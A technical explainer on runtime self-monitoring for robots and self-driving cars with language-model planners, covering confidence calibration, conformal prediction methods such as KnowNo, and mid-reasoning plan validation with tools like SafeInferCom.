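# Real-time self-monitoring in robots and autonomous vehicles with language-model planners

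## What does a language-model planner do, and what is there to monitor?

In real-time self-monitoring, a robot or vehicle checks its own perception, reasoning and plans for faults while it operates. The component that does this, called a runtime monitor, judges whether the system is failing or about to fail. Its alarm normally triggers a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as freezing the arm or pulling over. Engineers have long fitted machines with monitors, but some robots and driving systems now contain something new to monitor, a language-model planner. This is a language model, or a model built on one, that chooses the machine's next steps. Many of these planners write out reasoning before they act. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, gives a monitor evidence that older control software never produced, although researchers dispute how far it reflects the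 process behind the action.

A language model used as a planner can produce confident falsehoods, as chatbots sometimes do. A chatbot's user can discard the answer and ask again. Srikanth Thirumalai, vice president of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, said in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a machine in traffic can't refresh and try again.

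### Skills, motor commands and trajectories

In the oldest of the three common arrangements, engineers give the language model a fixed list of skills and it picks one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described such a system, SayCan, for a mobile robot with an arm in a kitchen. Each skill carries a short label such as "pick up the sponge". The language model supplies the probability that this label is the right next step, given the user's instruction and the steps already taken. A separately trained value function supplies the probability that the robot would complete the skill from where it now stands. SayCan multiplies the two:

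score(skill) = p(label | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | current state, label)

The robot runs the skill with the highest score, the system adds that skill's label to the prompt, and the cycle repeats until "done" scores highest. Suppose someone asks for an apple and there is none in view. The language model might give "pick up the apple" 0.6 and "find an apple" 0.3, while the value function gives them 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple. Ahn and colleagues defined 551 skills and tested the system on 101 real kitchen tasks. Multiplying the two scores nearly doubled performance compared with versions that lacked this step.

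SayCan's language model received no feedback on whether a step had worked. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the prompt still listed it as picked up. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text to the prompt stating whether the last skill succeeded, which objects were present, and which sub-goals the robot had reached. The tests used a simulated table, with noise added to the camera image and the arm's placements. Sorting blocks into matching bowls succeeded in 56% of episodes when the planner received only a list of objects, 70% when it also received success reports, and 82% when it received the list and a description of progress. On another task, the rate fell from 52% to 46% with success reports, a difference of three episodes in fifty that may be due to chance. Scripts in the simulator supplied the feedback, so these figures are closer to what good monitoring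 could achieve than to what a fallible detector on a real robot would deliver.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs the motion itself, such as small changes in the gripper's position, so it doesn't need the list. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides these models into a perception module, a "brain" that is increasingly a pretrained vision-language model, and an action module. Some action modules divide each movement into bins and predict the bins one at a time, as a language model predicts words. Others generate a whole stretch of continuous motion at once by starting from random numbers and refining them. A monitor can read the probability of each predicted bin, but with a continuous generator it usually has to draw several samples and see how much they disagree. Many systems also combine the two levels,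 using a slow model to set subtasks for a fast one that moves the arm.

Not all VLAs show their reasoning. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that insert an intermediate step between instruction and action. This step may be a named subtask, a description of the motion, the locations of objects, or in one case a generated picture of the desired result. The format is more uniform in driving, where the model outputs a reasoning trace together with a trajectory, which is the vehicle's planned path over the next few seconds, given as a series of timed positions.

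### One planning step in Alpamayo 1.5

The best-documented open example is Alpamayo, a family of driving models from the chip maker NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), each planning step uses images from four cameras, which provide a wide and a telephoto view ahead and a view across to each side. The model receives four frames from each camera, covering the last 0.4 seconds, and 16 points that record the car's recent motion. It can also take a navigation instruction in plain words.

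A vision-language model with 8.2 billion parameters processes all this and writes a short trace, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the first model of the family, gives an example from roadworks, where the car is "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers". Traces take this form because the annotators of the training data tied each one to at most one decision about speed, from a list of seven, and one about lateral position, from a list of eight. They could cite only causes visible up to that moment. A trace that names a definite manoeuvre gives a monitor something to test, unlike a remark about sunny weather and the need for caution.

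A second network, the action expert, has 2.3 billion parameters and works from the first network's internal representation. It generates 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration *a* and a curvature *κ* for each tenth of a second. A simple model of a moving vehicle then turns these into speed *v*, heading *θ* and position:

v(next) = v + 0.1·a

θ(next) = θ + 0.1·κ·v + 0.005·κ·a

A car travelling straight at 10 metres per second with an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared slows to 9.8 metres per second after one tick of 0.1 seconds, and moves 0.99 metres in that time. Sixty-four ticks make a path of 6.4 seconds. Because the path is calculated from accelerations and curvatures, a vehicle could roughly follow it, but the calculation does not prevent the path from running into barriers.

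The "10 Hz" on the model card is the rate of camera frames and path points. The figure of about ten plans a second comes from *Alpamayo-R1*, which reports that a full step of the earlier model takes 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 metres in that time. Low-level controllers below the planner smooth the trajectory and turn it into steering and braking. They normally run on a shorter cycle, since the car needs corrections between plans. At full rate the car drives only the first tenth of a second or so of each plan before a new one replaces it. A single bad plan may therefore do no harm, but the same mistake in twenty consecutive plans causes two seconds of wrong driving.

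The family has grown quickly. NVIDIA (2026) gives these figures in a fact sheet updated in August:

| Model | Parameters | 2026 release | Path error, best of six (m) | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) | 10 billion | January | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | March | 0.916 | 1.37 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | August | 0.911 | 1.50 |

The path error measures how far predictions are from the path a recorded driver took. The model produces six trajectories, and the metric uses only the average distance of the closest one. This makes the model look more accurate than it would be in use, because a car has to drive one trajectory without knowing which is best. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a half-billion-parameter version had a best-of-six error of 0.96 metres, but its most likely trajectory was off by 2.1 metres on the same kind of data.

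The AlpaSim score comes from simulation in which the model's own actions move the car. NVIDIA points out that such tests reveal collisions and close encounters that replaying recorded drives misses. If the score keeps its 2025 definition, it is the average number of kilometres between close encounters or departures from the road, so the largest model manages about one and a half. The score shows how often a monitor would be needed in these simulated scenes, though it does not estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic. The card for Alpamayo 1.5 gives different figures for the same model: a path error of 1.11 metres and a score of 0.81. That path error comes from fewer samples, but the score comes from nearly the same number of simulated scenes (910 against 913), so the size of the test does not explain the gap in the score. The card's headline gains in planning accuracy and reasoning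 quality are those of the half-billion-parameter model from 2025.

### What a monitor can read, and who judges

A monitor can attach at six points along such a step. The first is the input, where it can check how closely the images resemble those the model trained on. A junction under snow is a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of operation and those of training or calibration. Such a shift weakens the grounds for trusting the plan, though the plan may still be right. The second is confidence in the choice, which in SayCan could be the gap between the best-scoring skill and the runner-up. The third is the reasoning trace, which a monitor can compare with the scene or with the planned motion. The fourth is the activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes, in which a small classifier may find patterns that precede failure. The fifth is the proposed action,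 which a monitor can check before the machine carries it out, for example to see whether the path crosses a kerb or the arm passes through the table. The sixth is progress during execution, such as whether the block is in the bowl, or whether the car is where the plan from a second ago placed it. Only this last check concerns what actually happened, so it can't catch a problem before it occurs.

Monitors also differ in how much they depend on the planner they check. A self-report is the planner's own statement of its confidence or of the correctness of its plan. For example, someone could prompt the kitchen robot's planner for its confidence in its chosen skill, "pick up the apple", and it might output 90%. An internal monitor is a separate component that reads the planner's trace, activations or candidate actions. In the kitchen robot, it could read the scores of all the skills and raise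 an alarm when the top two are nearly equal. An external check takes only the proposed or executed action from the planner and evaluates it using independent information. The real-world version of Huang and colleagues' success detector is an external check, since it uses only a camera image and the identity of the skill the robot just ran.

Suppose a car approaches roadworks with a plan to stay in its lane. The self-report is the planner's statement that the plan is safe. An internal monitor might read the planner's reasoning trace and find a nudge to the right that is missing from the trajectory. An external check would ignore the reasoning and test the trajectory against lidar measurements of the barriers' positions. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Thirumalai describes a working system of roughly this last kind, a separate onboard validation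 layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law and blocks those that fail.

It is hard to judge from outside how independent that validation layer is. Waymo calls it AI-based, and its earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the outputs of the same foundation model that generates the trajectories. If the layer relied only on those signals, an object the model failed to perceive could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo does not say how much other information the layer uses.

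### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, when nothing is wrong, or commit a missed detection, when something is wrong and no alarm comes. Imagine a household robot that attempts 1,000 pick-ups, of which 50 fail:

| | Pick-up fails | Pick-up succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 60 (false alarms) |
| No alarm | 10 (missed detections) | 890 |

For example, a monitor might check 1,000 cases, 50 of which are failures, and raise 100 alarms, 40 of them correct. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 40 out of 100, or 0.40. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor catches, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.53, and is high only when both are high. Accuracy would be misleading because this monitor is right in 930 of the 1,000 cases, while a monitor that never raised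 an alarm would be right in 950.

Precision also depends on how rare failure is. If only one attempt in 1,000 fails, the same monitor, with 80% recall and false alarms on 6.3% of good attempts, raises nearly eighty false alarms for each true one. A robot in a kitchen can pause and look again with little harm, but a car that brakes hard for no reason is a hazard. A test set with many failures will therefore make a monitor look much more usable than it would be on the road.

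None of these counts includes lead time, the interval between the alarm and the failure. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 2.3 seconds to stop. If it starts braking at the alarm and hits something 1.5 seconds later, it is still moving at about 18 km/h, yet the table would count that alarm as a success. A success detector has no lead time because it reports a dropped apple only after the drop, which is good enough when the robot can pick the apple up again.

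### Where these planners run today

Most of the published evidence on robots comes from research. SayCan and Inner Monologue were laboratory systems, and Qin and colleagues still list work on real robots as an open problem. They also report a newer approach, in which a general-purpose model controls the arm without robot-specific training. With this approach, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate in their comparison, 22.48% over 42 simulated tasks. The best trained robot policy they list averaged 19.34%. These results do not show how many robots on sale use a language-model planner.

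Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, and their driving system includes a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini. Waymo says such models are too slow for real-time control and have limited spatial awareness, so the model does not steer but supplies "hints" to a faster system that combines camera, lidar and radar data. In one of the company's examples, a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, and the model's signal prompts the car to turn round or take another route. Waymo has a commercial reason to stress the limits of a single end-to-end model, because it competes with firms that favour one, but it does use its language model only for hints in its own fleet.

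Alpamayo is a development tool. NVIDIA describes the published models as cloud-based teachers that carmakers can distil into smaller models for the car's own computer, which means training a compact network to reproduce a large one's behaviour. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) also lists data labelling and the evaluation of smaller onboard models as uses. Work on running Alpamayo itself in vehicles has so far been limited to tests and preparations. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that one test vehicle drove through city traffic without human intervention, but gives no mileage for the test. *Alpamayo1.5-10B*, an undated page from the Japanese chip maker Renesas, announces a version of the model for the company's automotive platform but gives no release date. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026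 or early 2027, and its director of autonomous vehicle research, Marco Pavone, has warned against treating download counts as deployment.

Distillation can make it harder to monitor such a car through its reasoning. If a carmaker trains the small model only on the large one's trajectories, the resulting planner may drive much like Alpamayo but produce no reasoning traces. If it does produce traces, a monitor that reads them would still need to be tested again on the model used in the vehicle, because NVIDIA's published evidence on traces covers only the teacher models.

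## Can a planner tell when it is unsure?

A robot that could identify its doubtful plans could stop and ask before carrying them out. To do this, it needs confidence scores that are calibrated, or that at least rank plans well. Scores are calibrated if plans given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time. They rank plans well if plans that fail tend to have lower scores than plans that succeed. Suppose half of a robot's plans fail, and the planner gives 99% to every good plan and 97% to every bad one. The ranking is perfect, but anyone who read 97% as the chance of success would let every bad plan go ahead. If the planner gave every plan 50%, the scores would be calibrated but useless for distinguishing good plans from bad ones.

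### Ways to get a confidence figure

SayCan took its figures from the probabilities that a language model assigned to a fixed list of labels. A planner that writes its next step in free text is harder to score. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long sentence scores low even if the step it describes is a good one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, avoided this problem with a method called KnowNo. The planner writes four candidate steps. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list, and the planner picks a letter. The probabilities of the five letters serve as the confidences. In a simulated task with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", a robot with the same target for success asked for help 79% of the time when it used letter probabilities and every time when it used sentence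 probabilities. The letters also introduced a bias, as GPT-3.5 tended to favour D and E over A and B.

A simpler method is to ask the planner for its confidence as a percentage, which is a self-report. Some versions have the model reason first, and others put the question in a new chat session that contains the finished answer.

Agreement among repeated samples can indicate how confident a planner is without access to its probabilities. Ren and colleagues ran the planner 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it ranked each option first. The counts worked well when the target success rate was modest. In some scenarios, however, all 20 runs missed the correct option, giving it a confidence of zero, and asking for more help stopped improving the results. The method also takes 20 times as much computation.

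Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, merged several estimates into one, in a method called CURE. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model processes the instruction, the scene description and the finished plan, and small networks use its activations to estimate how ambiguous the instruction is (A, from 0 to 1), how likely the plan is to succeed (p), and how unfamiliar the task is (D). For D, one network with fixed random weights turns each task into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to copy that output on known tasks. On a new kind of task the copy is poor, and D is the size of the error. The combined uncertainty is

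U = 1 − (1 − 0.6·A)·p + 30·D

When p is 0.9 and D is 0.002, U is 0.16 for a clear instruction (A = 0) and 0.70 for an ambiguous one (A = 1). D has no upper limit, so U can exceed 1 and is not a probability of failure.

Yin and colleagues tested how well such estimates rank tasks by success on KnowNo's kitchen and tabletop tasks. Their measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none:

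| Source of confidence | Kitchen | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.221 | 0.328 |
| Stated percentage after written reasoning | 0.247 | 0.312 |
| Stated percentage from a fresh session | 0.111 | 0.282 |
| Probability of the chosen letter | 0.336 | 0.302 |
| Yes-or-no question: is the instruction ambiguous? | 0.433 | not tested |
| Combined estimate (CURE) | 0.454 | 0.635 |

CURE performed best, but its networks had the advantage of training on successes and failures in tasks of the same kind. The stated percentages and letter probabilities came from models without that training. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that CURE needs new training for each set of tasks, and that they have not calibrated its output to actual success rates.

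The most informative row is the ambiguity question, which asks a language model only whether the instruction makes the intended object and destination clear. In the kitchen, the answer tracked success better than any stated percentage and almost as well as the full combination. Many instructions in these tasks are deliberately vague, so a robot that guesses will often be wrong, and detecting vague wording helps predict those failures. It would not help when the instruction is clear but the robot misidentifies the object.

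These correlations don't show that a language model can report its own internal state. A stated 60% might reflect something inside the network, or the model might derive it from the wording of the task, as an outside reader could. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded software agents built on four models, on tasks of up to 50 steps, and compared each agent's stated confidence with a baseline that used only the number of the current step. The stated confidence did not consistently outperform the baseline. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps. Yin's and Lin's teams both compared reports with outcomes. A direct test of introspection would change something inside the network and check whether the report changed with it. A runtime monitor needs to predict outcomes, and for that purpose a self-report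 is a weak signal that cruder ones can match.

There is less evidence on calibration than on ranking. Ren and colleagues took the letter probabilities at face value and added options, most confident first, until their total passed a chosen level. With the level set at 76% on a real kitchen robot, the selected options included an acceptable one 87% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the last option added pushes the total past the chosen level. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports the opposite error in a much smaller model, Gemma3-1B, which before fine-tuning put high confidence in a wrong action on every validation question of the paper's navigation tasks. Both planners' confidence figures would need correction before they could serve as success rates.

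### Turning confidence into a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making such a correction. It measures how far the planner's confidence falls short on examples with known answers, and uses the result to set a threshold. Ren and colleagues apply it to language-model planners.

They collect *n* scenarios of the kind the robot will meet, and a person marks the correct option in each. Every scenario then gets a score:

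s = 1 − (confidence in the correct option)

A high score means that the planner had little confidence in the right answer. The user chooses a tolerable error rate *e*, and the threshold *q* is the k-th smallest of the *n* scores, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − e)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q. The options it keeps form the prediction set, the set of options that the method cannot rule out at the chosen error rate.

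The new situation has a score too, although nobody knows it, because nobody has marked the correct option. If the situation comes from the same source as the calibration scenarios, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The correct option drops out of the set only if this score is larger than *q*. The chance that it stays is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which gives

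P(correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − e

With 19 calibration scenarios and an error rate of 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, options with a confidence of at least 0.3 remain. For example, a planner might have four options for "place the bowl in the microwave", with confidences of 0.55, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.04. The first two remain, say the plastic bowl and the metal bowl, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the confidences were 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, only one option would remain and the robot would act. The robot also asks when no option has a confidence of at least 0.3.

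Nineteen scenarios are too few for some error rates. For *e* = 0.01, the formula calls for the 20th smallest of 19 scores, which does not exist, so the robot has to keep every option and always asks. Avoiding this takes at least 99 scenarios. The 90% in the example is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a robot has only one. With 19 scenarios, there is about a one in twelve chance that the true rate is below 80%. Ren and colleagues use 400 scenarios and set the threshold more strictly than the target requires. To be 99% sure of a true rate of at least 85%, they have to aim for about 89%.

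The proof does not assume that the planner's confidences are accurate. A planner with inaccurate confidences still gets the guarantee, but its prediction sets are larger, so the robot asks for help more often. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues' untrained Gemma3-1B met a 95% target only because all six possible actions stayed in the set at every step, which left every decision to the human. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 as the planner in their kitchen tasks, the rate of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

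The 67% and 87% for PaLM-2L come from a real mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. Without help, the planner chose correctly in 62% of tasks. When the researchers used the raw probabilities and tuned the cut-off to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans, the robot asked for help in 81% of tasks. With KnowNo, the robot completed 76% of tasks, fewer than it planned correctly, because its low-level skills worked only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers completed tasks only if the robot can carry out the chosen step and the person answers its questions correctly. *LBAP* (2024), a successor to KnowNo, addresses execution by also estimating whether an action is feasible, much as SayCan's value function did.

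This form of the method needs a list of options and someone to ask, so it suits a kitchen robot better than a car on a motorway. For models that output continuous motion, researchers have set conformal thresholds on failure scores that a monitor computes during the motion.

### Plans of several steps

A 90% guarantee for each step gives a much weaker guarantee for the whole plan. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds 59% of the time. Real steps are not independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that confidence can be calibrated at every step without being calibrated for the whole run.

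Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans. Each calibration example is a full sequence of situations in which all the earlier steps were correct, and its score is 1 minus the lowest confidence the planner gave to a correct step. If a plan's correct steps had confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, its score is 0.4. The threshold comes from these scores in the usual way, and the robot applies it at every step. All the correct steps meet the threshold exactly when the one with the lowest confidence does, so the robot can build the sets one at a time, without knowing what comes later, and the guarantee holds for the complete plan. The calibration examples can leave out earlier mistakes because a run with a mistake already counts as a failure.

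In a test of this method, a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's tastes, only some of which were in the prompt. The target success rate was 75%. Over 50 trials, the arm planned correctly in 76% and finished the task in 74%, compared with 41% and 38% for the planner without help. It needed help at 58% of the steps and asked at least once in 92% of the trials. A robot that asks this often would be of little use to someone who wanted to leave it unattended, although some of the questions were unavoidable because the prompt left out so many preferences.

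### Asking less often

Two later projects tried to reduce the number of questions by improving the confidences that conformal prediction starts from. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) changed the language model's prompt but not the model itself. Before deployment, they give the model tasks with their correct options, and it explains in writing why those options are valid. These explanations go into a knowledge base. When a new instruction arrives, the system adds the three most similar entries to the prompt, and the planner writes out its reasoning about ambiguity and safety before it chooses. The planner can then output the valid options directly ("direct prediction"), or the system can run conformal prediction on the planner's letter probabilities.

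Liang and colleagues tested both versions on 200 kitchen tasks with safety hazards, using GPT-4 Turbo and a conformal target of 85%:

| Measure (%) | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (the set contains what the user meant) | 84.5 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| Asked for help | 77.5 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Asked although the task was clear | 51.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Wrong, among cases where it acted without asking | 35.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 |
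| Set contained an unsafe option | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Needless questions nearly disappear, and the direct version does best on everything except the overall help rate, where a lower figure is not always better because many of the tasks are ambiguous. Liang and colleagues point out that direct prediction has no guarantee of success, but the difference from conformal prediction is smaller than it sounds. A success rate of 96.5% is 193 tasks out of 200. If those tasks are a fair sample of what the robot will meet, and nobody tuned the method on them, a standard calculation puts the true rate above about 93% with 95% confidence. Conformal prediction also assumes a fair sample. Its real advantage is that the user can choose the error rate in advance.

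In Yin and colleagues' comparison, however, confidence from introspective planning had almost no correlation with success in the kitchen (0.030). They suggest the planner's high success rate may be the reason, since it leaves few failures to rank. That is plausible, but it also means the planner's good results are not evidence that its confidence would flag the remaining failures.

In CoFineLLM, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model itself with a two-part loss. The usual part rewards confidence in the correct action. The added part penalises the most confident wrong action by the amount its confidence exceeds the cut-off, and applies mainly when the correct action is already in the prediction set. With a cut-off of 0.3, a correct action at 0.55 and a wrong one at 0.35, the penalty is about 0.05 before weighting. If the correct action were at 0.1, the penalty would nearly vanish and training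 would concentrate on getting the answer right. The cut-off shifts as the model changes, so training recalculates it at intervals.

They trained Gemma3-1B in a simulated grid world with missions such as putting a yellow ball next to a red key, and compared it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning:

| Target | Steps needing help: ordinary | Steps needing help: CoFineLLM | Missions without help: ordinary | Missions without help: CoFineLLM |
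|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement over the untrained model, which needed help at every step. CoFineLLM's extra gain shrinks as the target success rate rises, so it is smallest at the high targets that anyone worried about safety would want. With a target of 85% and 400 calibration missions, conformal prediction should succeed a little over 85% of the time, but CoFineLLM succeeded in 97% of missions. Missions with several workable plans might explain the excess, but in any case the planner asked for more help than an 85% target required.

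### How much the guarantee covers

The guaranteed rate is an average over all the situations a robot meets. Suppose nine tenths of a household robot's instructions are routine and one tenth involve a hazard. If the prediction set contains the right option in 98% of the routine cases and 20% of the hazardous ones, the overall rate is just over 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. KnowNo showed a somewhat similar pattern in Liang and colleagues' test. Its overall success rate was within half a percentage point of the target, but when the robot acted without asking, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Errors in those cases do the most harm because no person is there to catch them.

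One remedy is to calibrate each kind of situation separately, with a stricter threshold for the hazardous kind. Each kind then has its own guarantee, but this requires enough examples of each and works only for kinds that someone has anticipated and the robot can recognise at the time. Better reasoning also helps, as the drop from 35.3% to 21.6% with introspective planning indicates. Even then, a single surviving option does not show that the planner understood the request. Ren and colleagues describe a robot told to put the soda in the drawer, in a kitchen with two drawers. Only the top drawer stayed in the set, because the language model tends to favour it. The person happened to mean that drawer, so the test counted this as a success.

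The guarantee also depends on calibration data that resemble the situations in use. In KnowNo's experiments, the researchers ensured an exact match by drawing calibration and test scenarios from the same templates. The object detector often confused toy items of similar dark colours, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they changed both sets of scenarios to keep such items apart. The planner works from a text description of the scene, and if that description is wrong, its list of options may not include a correct one. In a real home, the mix of objects and requests would drift away from any fixed calibration set, and the method would not detect that the guarantee no longer held.

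Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the calibration data where the robot will work, from the person it will work for. This is practical for a single kitchen, since labelling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer plans, but the labels would need renewing as conditions change. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that a threshold can still work in a new environment. They took the threshold from their original grid world to one with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and ran 80 missions with a target of 95%. CoFineLLM succeeded in 98.1% of them and the ordinary fine-tuned model in 95.1%. Both models had achieved 98.7% in the original world, so their success rates could fall by 3.7 points and still meet the target, and the ordinary model's fell by 3.6. The new world was also smaller and had the same four types of mission. The result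 is encouraging for new objects in a familiar kind of task, but it is little evidence that the threshold would still work if the task itself changed or the robot made errors in perception.

Even perfect calibration data would leave a third limit. The "correct" option in these experiments is the one the user wants, and users can want unsafe things. Liang and colleagues include instructions such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave". A method that reliably keeps the user's intention in the set will keep that option, and if no other option remains, the robot will go ahead. Calibration can account for safety if labellers mark only safe options as correct, and Liang and colleagues build their knowledge base from options that people selected as both safe and compliant. The share of sets with an unsafe option fell from 7% to 3%, but the share of tasks in which the robot would carry out an unsafe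 action without asking was 1.0% (two tasks) for KnowNo and 1.5% (three tasks) for the conformal version of introspective planning, too few to separate the methods. Liang and colleagues warn that using their estimates in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour, because the method cannot distinguish between types of uncertainty.

Asking a person gives some protection, since someone who sees the metal bowl on the list can reject it. But KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always answers faithfully, and someone asked about two tasks out of three may stop reading the questions carefully. A separate rule against metal in the microwave would block the action regardless of the planner's confidence or the person's choice.

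## Can a planner catch its own errors while it reasons?

A rule against putting metal in the microwave stops a single bad action. Plans can also fail because of the order of their actions, when one action makes a later one impossible even though each is harmless by itself. Software can find these faults before the robot moves if someone has specified what each action requires and what it changes.

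Many research systems run this test on the finished plan and send any errors back to the language model for another attempt. The checker in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports faults in the plan's syntax, in its meaning, and in whether its actions lead to the goal. With a reasoning model, which writes a long trace before its answer, a check at the end can come too late. The model may reach a valid plan halfway through the trace, then keep deliberating and replace it with one that fails. It may also make a mistake early and build on it for the rest of the trace. Neither case is dangerous as long as the robot waits for the check, but the robot loses a good plan or wastes time on a bad one. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore run the test while the model is still writing its trace.

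### Testing a plan in the middle of the trace

The test is formal plan validation, which is older than language models. A program called a validator checks a plan symbolically, using a file that defines the actions, a list of facts that are true at the start, and a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which a robot hand restacks blocks, the action "pick up" has three preconditions: nothing is on top of the block, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. The validator compares these with the current facts, updates the facts according to the action's definition, and moves to the next step, stopping if an action's preconditions don't hold. VAL, the validator that Xu and colleagues use, can output just whether the plan is valid or, as *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) describes, which preconditions failed.

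A validator can't process a reasoning trace, which is ordinary prose full of second thoughts. SafeInferCom's monitor gets round this by having the planner write out its plan so far on a side branch:

1. The monitor scans the trace for words that reasoning models tend to produce when they change direction, such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". At such a word it pauses generation, up to 20 times per trace.
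2. It saves the decoding state. This includes the model's stored computations on the text so far and the state of the random number generator that helps to select each next word.
3. On the side branch, it removes the "wait" and adds a fixed instruction to write down the action sequence that the reasoning implies. The model is to keep any mistakes and leave out options it has already rejected.
4. VAL tests the resulting plan and returns one of three verdicts: valid, safe but short of the goal, or unsafe. If the plan isn't valid, VAL also returns the first failing step and the reason.
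5. The monitor discards the branch, restores the saved state and lets the model resume.

Because the random state is the same as before, the model goes on to write exactly what it would have written without the pause. Used in this way, the monitor only observes. To correct errors as well, SafeInferCom ties an intervention to each verdict:

| Verdict | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Valid | Generation stops and the system returns this plan |
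| Safe but short of the goal | The model continues undisturbed; if it was about to end its reasoning, a prompt directs it to keep going |
| Unsafe | The system inserts the failing action, its position and the violated requirement into the trace, and the model continues from there |
| The same violation at three checkpoints in a row | A stronger prompt directs the model to reconsider its whole strategy |

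"Unsafe" is a broad term here. In the main tests it usually means that an action is impossible, not that it would hurt anyone.

### One error, from detection to correction

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace with a typical Blocksworld error. At the start, block 5 is on block 2, 2 is on 1, and 1 is on 4, while block 3 is alone on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2, 2 on 5, and 1 on 4. The model's plan first moves blocks 5 and 2 to the table, then puts 3 on 2 and 5 on 3. At step 9, it picks up block 2, even though blocks 3 and 5 are on top of it.

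In Bohnet and colleagues' method, the model reviews its own finished plan. Here the review identified the faulty step, but one of its two reasons, that block 2 was not on the table, was false. A validator would report only that the block has something on top of it. SafeInferCom would insert that diagnosis into the trace at the checkpoint where the faulty step first appeared.

A model can diagnose an error correctly and still fail to fix it. The model's second version lifted block 3 off block 2 first, but by then block 5 was on top of block 3, so step 9 failed again. Its third version put block 5 on the table, block 2 on 5, and block 3 on 2. These six steps solve the problem, since block 1 never left block 4. But the model then added a seventh step, picking up block 1 from the table, which made the whole plan invalid. If a model reasoning under SafeInferCom wrote "wait" after the sixth step,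 the validator would find a valid plan and the system would stop there.

### Results on 500 planning problems

Xu and colleagues generated 100 problems in each of five domains: Blocksworld, Logistics, Depots, Gripper and Miconic, which involves moving passengers by lift. They ran the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, an open reasoning model.

The researchers first observed the models without intervening. After an unsafe intermediate plan, the models revised existing actions, rather than only adding new ones, at the next checkpoint in 32% to 37% of cases on average, depending on the model. After a safe plan, they left the existing actions unchanged more than 91% of the time, so the revisions were not random, but most errors remained at the next checkpoint. The 32B model took an average of 3.9 checkpoints to get from an unsafe plan back to a safe one, and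 2.0 when SafeInferCom supplied the diagnosis.

Overwriting was concentrated in Miconic, where 27 of the 32 failures by the 32B model (84.4%) came after a valid plan had appeared. In the other four domains, the share ranged from 0% to 6.7%, for a total of two failures.

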